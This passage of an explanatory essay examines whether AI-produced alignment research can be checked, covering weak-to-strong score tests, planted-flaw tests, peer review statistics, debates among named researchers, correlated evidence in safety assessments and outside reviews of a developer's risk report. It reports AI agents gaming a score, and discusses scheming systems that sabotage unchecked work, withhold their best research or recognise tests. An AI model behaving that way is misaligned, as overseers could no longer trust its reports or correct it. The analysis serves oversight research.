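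**Answers that arrive later.** A developer could have an overseer label forecasts today, train the student on her labels, and score it once the events have happened. The answers can't have leaked into pretraining, because they don't exist yet. The test needs many questions. With 100 resolved questions and accuracies of 60% for the overseer, 80% for the student and 90% for the ceiling model, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.16 if their errors are independent. A measured PGR of two thirds would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about a third to almost one. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.05. The ceiling model also needs a separate set of resolved questions to train on. The method can't test claims that later events don't resolve, such as whether a research agenda was worth pursuing.

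**Planted flaws.** Leike suggests taking an answer and deliberately damaging it. Even if nobody knows how good the original was, the damaged copy is almost certainly worse, so a student that has learned the right concept should prefer the original. He warns that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural, and proposes training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This tests whether a student catches the flaws that people or models know how to plant, but not the flaws that all of them overlook.

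**Extrapolation.** The remaining option is to measure how recovery changes as the gap between supervisor and student grows on tasks with known answers, then extend the trend to tasks without them. But in the 2023 results, with the supervisor held fixed, recovery rose with student size on the language benchmarks and fell on the chess puzzles, so a developer who measured only one would have predicted the wrong trend for the other.

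## Whether alignment research can be delegated and checked

The AI agents that raised the recovery score from 0.23 to 0.97 were doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The score was computed from known answers, and some of the agents gamed it. Much alignment research has no such score. If AI systems do most of this research, people will have to decide whether to trust it before using it to build more powerful systems.

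In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposes building an automated researcher that is just good enough to make more progress than people can, while people focus on evaluating its work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that this is no harder than having people solve the whole problem. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could also build a safe system at the level of the best human researchers, and would then have its help. People could keep evaluating the AI while it carries on with its research, and step in when they find a problem.

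### What peer review suggests

Leike thinks alignment research, like most work, is easier to evaluate than to produce. His most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper, and they agreed to accept the highest-rated papers 94% of the time.

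The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. If they chose at random, they would agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the papers. At 77% agreement they disagree on 23 papers, and about half of those are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The second committee would therefore reject 11 or 12 of the first committee's 25 choices, or nearly half. The reviews contain real information, but a developer couldn't rely on one such review to decide whether a powerful system is safe. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong. Leike himself limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

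He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason not to hold AI research to a standard that human research has never met, but it doesn't show that either is reliable enough for safety.

Leike cautions that evaluators can miss flaws in work designed to fool them. Go programs that play better than any person still lose to simple tricks, so even a skilled judge can have blind spots that an adversary can exploit. Alignment research would also influence how developers build the next AI systems, so a power-seeking system would have an incentive to corrupt it. Leike concludes that people should distrust the automated researcher's work and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate.

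In a discussion with other researchers, Leike separated two versions of the claim that evaluating alignment proposals is easier than writing them. In the strong version, people can recognise good proposals without help, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting many good proposals would matter far less, because an AI can always write more. Leike thought this version was unlikely to be true. He was more optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

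### Can a less able judge recognise the flaw?

The weaker version depends on assistants being able to explain what is wrong with a proposal. Christiano thinks they usually can, since confirming a correctly identified flaw is much easier than finding it. He accepts that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. But in a long review, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expects good work to quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer, depending on the kind of work.

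Wentworth objects that very few of the possible ten-page proposals that could convince an expert would actually work, because working is a demanding extra condition. Christiano replies that the same argument applies to proposals by people, however clever they are, so it doesn't show that delegating to AI is worse. He suggests thinking instead about delegating to sociopathic people, or to people with slightly different strengths. Wentworth answers that someone who writes her own proposal can also judge it by how she reached it. A reader of an AI's proposal has only the text, and the AI may not have used the reasoning it presents.

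Counting documents doesn't show which ones an AI will write, so this argument alone is inconclusive. A more important question is whether an expert reviewer would recognise the flaws in actual alignment research when a critic points them out.

Some mistakes in AI-produced alignment research are easy to recognize once someone points them out. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that builds a test for *scheming*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing an objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the filename can work out that it is being tested. A reviewer might never think to check for this, because a human researcher is unlikely to make the mistake, but she would understand the problem as soon as someone mentioned it.

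Other leaks are harder to confirm. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might identify a test from its style. The reviewer would need an experiment to confirm this, such as running the same test in several styles and comparing the results, because a critic can't demonstrate it by quoting a line from the test.

Experts may also not recognise some flaws even after a long explanation. Suppose an AI trains a small model to deceive people, finds a method that detects the deception, and concludes that the method would work on the developer's next large system. A critic objects that the small model is too different from the large one. The reviewer understands the objection, but she still has to judge how much the difference matters, and other experts may judge differently. Debate and AI critics can make sure she hears the objection, but they may not give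 her a way to settle it.

### When one unchecked property is enough

A reviewer who can check most properties of a proposal may still be unable to check one that she needs. Wentworth gives the example of a buyer who sits at her new desk for months with a sore neck before noticing that the chair and screen force her to hold her head at an awkward angle. She couldn't easily have seen the problem in the shop, so it didn't affect her decision to buy, and the manufacturer had little reason to prevent it. Wentworth expects AI systems to produce alignment research with the same kind of fault, because the people who delegate it don't fully understand what they want or what to look for.

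Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this point. He described Christiano as thinking that verification is generally easy and that delegation is therefore viable. Christiano said the description wasn't accurate at all, though he doubted he could explain the disagreement productively. Others who share much of Christiano's outlook defend the narrower claim that verification is usually easier than generation. For instance, a shopper who overlooks a fault in a fridge is still much better off than if she had tried to build the fridge herself.

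That reply works for fridges because an unnoticed fault rarely does much harm. Wentworth argues that if people can't survive a powerful AI system unless it has a certain property, and they can't check that property, then delegating the work is unsafe even if they can check everything else. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether it understands words like "human" and "dead" as people do in unfamiliar situations.

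One objection is that "strategically deceptive" covers many kinds of behaviour, some of which people can detect. Suppose a developer trains 100 systems, of which 20 are deceptive, and its tests catch 18 of those. If it discards the 18, 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive, so the chance of picking a deceptive system at random falls from 20% to 2.4%. The developer also learns that its training method often produces deception, which is a good reason to stop and change the method.

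How much partial checking helps depends on the stakes and on how the developer responds to a failed test. A 2.4% risk might be acceptable for a system that can do only limited damage, but not for one that could permanently take control from people. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the tests find nothing, the training may produce more of the deception that the tests miss. Partial checking is therefore most useful when a developer treats a failed test as a reason to distrust the whole training method, rather than just training the fault away.

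### Plans whose consequences nobody can foresee

In a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell by inspecting an advanced AI's output whether that output will have good consequences. He reasons that the consequences depend on how the real world works, which people only partly understand, and that the AI considers options they wouldn't think of.

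Yudkowsky believes that someone will have to use AI for a "pivotal" task, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already do this themselves, the AI's plan must rely on something they don't know, if only that these particular actions lead to the desired result. People then can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. If they could, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than people in that domain. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe for people to use after checking it.

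He compares the problem to showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, they couldn't tell why the air would come out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. They could test it by switching it on and feeling the air, but testing isn't an option for a plan that might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's argument applies more strongly to some kinds of output than to others. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, yet people can check them with the help of Lean. So people can check some outputs that are far beyond what they could produce themselves. Leike uses a theorem-proving system as his example of a fairly safe AI that would clearly help alignment research, since it could also verify programs and find security holes. But nobody can specify "this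 plan leaves the world in a good state" as exactly as a theorem, and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans of that kind.

Supporters of delegation can also answer that they could accumulate many modest results and check each one, instead of relying on one decisive output. But the developer eventually has to decide from all these results whether to release the next system, and that decision has consequences in the world.

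### How careful research can mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this last decision. They describe a programme in which people and copies of one AI agent study whether its more capable successor is safe. The programme produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the one after it. With each generation, people hand over more of the research.

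Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a research programme whose agents aren't scheming but whose assessment contains serious errors that nobody notices, so the developer releases a dangerous system believing it is safe. They set aside the cases where the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research, and where the programme fails to find a solution and recognises that it has failed.

They trace these errors to fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something look like a bus. Deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a more capable one is also fuzzy, and much harder to supervise. Tasks that look precise also involve these judgements. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to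 look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and what to report.

Human research contains bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think errors in AI research will be harder to notice. Training on reviewers' approval favours the mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. They can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Some of their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow.

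The errors could also spread. People currently choose most of the measures that automated researchers try to improve, such as the performance gap recovered. If agents start designing the measures, a subtle flaw in one will affect every later study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues support this mostly by argument. They cite cheating and false reports from current models, which show that AI systems make serious errors in difficult work, but many of those errors are still fairly easy to catch. The paper doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss errors in AI-written alignment research compared with human-written research.

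### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every study is correct, a developer can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, an error in that theory could undermine all of them.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that an agent is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. The developer runs ten tests, each half as likely to come back clean if the agent is scheming as if it isn't, and all ten come back clean. If the tests are independent, these results divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,100.

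Now suppose that the tests work like this only if a shared assumption is true, which has a probability of 90%. If it is false, a scheming agent passes every test as easily as an honest one. Ten clean results then multiply the odds of scheming by

0.9/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

The probability falls only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the earlier figure. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the second term stays at 0.1 however many the agent passes, so the probability can't fall below about 2.4%. The developer would learn more by testing the assumption.

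Even if none of the ten papers contains a false statement, a reviewer could check each one carefully and still accept a badly wrong total. She could correct for an assumption she knows about, but there may be others she hasn't noticed. The papers may share a method or a training process, and the human reviewers may share a bias. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

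Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling can solve this problem in its present form. These methods split a question into parts and rely on the answers being easy to combine. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. A developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

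Their proposals include having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read. They also suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how often reviewers miss errors in this kind of work, or at least planted ones.

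### Feedback that is safe to collect

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research may lack feedback that is both safe and direct. Physicists, by contrast, could correct their mistake about the aether because they could run experiments, and a wrong result did no great harm.

The note compares this with training an AI to make money. A developer could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, and finally of a whole company. Each step measures more directly what the developer wants and carries more financial and legal risk, but even the last could provide useful feedback without a catastrophe. Similarly, people may disagree about the merits of an idea for making AI more capable, but they can eventually see whether it improves the results, and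 getting that feedback is fairly safe even if the more capable system turns out to be unsafe.

The most direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it harms people. The safer alternatives are indirect, such as testing weaker models or asking experts whether the research looks good. This raises the worry that automated research could improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety, even if alignment is solvable.

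Whether that happens depends partly on how much researchers can learn about stronger models from weaker ones. If each generation differs only slightly from the last, mistakes may show up while they are still harmless. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a system may have no reason to deceive its developers until it is capable enough to benefit. Evidence from weaker systems can't rule this out, so his objection is hard to test safely.

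Carlsmith is more optimistic because alignment research includes several kinds of work. Some of it is what he calls "number-go-up" research, which is judged by whether a measurement improved. Anthropic's tests of automated researchers on ten kinds of misbehaviour are a clear example. More of it resembles ordinary science, where researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this sort of work, as well as mathematics.

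He is less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. Thousands of automated researchers could test debate, study how training generalizes and look for ways to detect scheming.

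This is a sensible order of work, and it answers the claim that alignment research has no safe feedback. But the empirical work must still support a conclusion about untested systems, and drawing that conclusion is one of the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. How much of the research can be delegated depends on how far the conclusion goes beyond what has been tested.

### Checking the researcher as well as the research

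Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. To evaluate the research itself, people can read it on their own or with help from AI assistants. He doubts this can always work. For example, it seems hard to help average online crowdworkers judge new research in string theory.

A developer could study the AI system instead of checking its research directly. They could test it on research questions with known answers, see how its behaviour changes as the questions get harder, and examine its internal activity. If it does careful and honest work where people can check, that is some evidence that it does the same elsewhere. Employers rely on similar evidence when they trust an experienced specialist whose work they can't fully follow.

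The two approaches can make up for each other's weaknesses, and Carlsmith expects developers to combine them. Leike warns against relying mainly on generalization, because a developer who no longer evaluates the work cannot tell when the generalization stops holding. He wants people to be able to check any part of the work, even if they check only a sample.

Evaluations of an AI system are much less reliable if it is scheming. An AI that wants to deceive its developers has a reason to do good work on the questions they can check and sabotage the rest. It might also hold back its best research, and even people who can tell good research from bad can't evaluate what they never receive. Carlsmith thinks getting safe research out of a scheming system would probably require strong ways of checking the research itself. He would prefer to avoid or detect the scheming first.

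He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar evaluation problems in other fields and have a commercial reason to solve them. But the solutions may arrive after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, when there is less time to use them.

### An outside review of a real safety claim

Developers already have to combine evidence about their models to judge risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models.

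These different kinds of evidence may not be independent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the tests of the finished models are weaker evidence. The experience with earlier models may also be weaker evidence, since Anthropic would have judged those models partly by similar tests.

The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. If Claude identified a gap, readers could check whether it was real. Claude's approval would be much weaker evidence, because a model with a hidden fault might overlook or conceal it.

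In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

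The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. That makes the conclusion less useful for later models, because limited capability is no longer reassuring once a model is capable enough. The review also shows that outsiders can find gaps in a safety argument even when they can't establish whether the model is safe.

The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

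METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The access helped, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

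The same access led METR to question another of Anthropic's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. How much AI speeds up research should be easier to measure than whether a model has hidden goals, yet informed reviewers could still disagree with the developer about it.

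Part of the difficulty is that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She worries that auditors are being asked to verify safety claims before anyone has worked out what would count as verification.

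Christiano, who has long argued that AI can help people oversee AI, doesn't think developers have solved these problems. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He based this on the recent growth in AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he also says the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.
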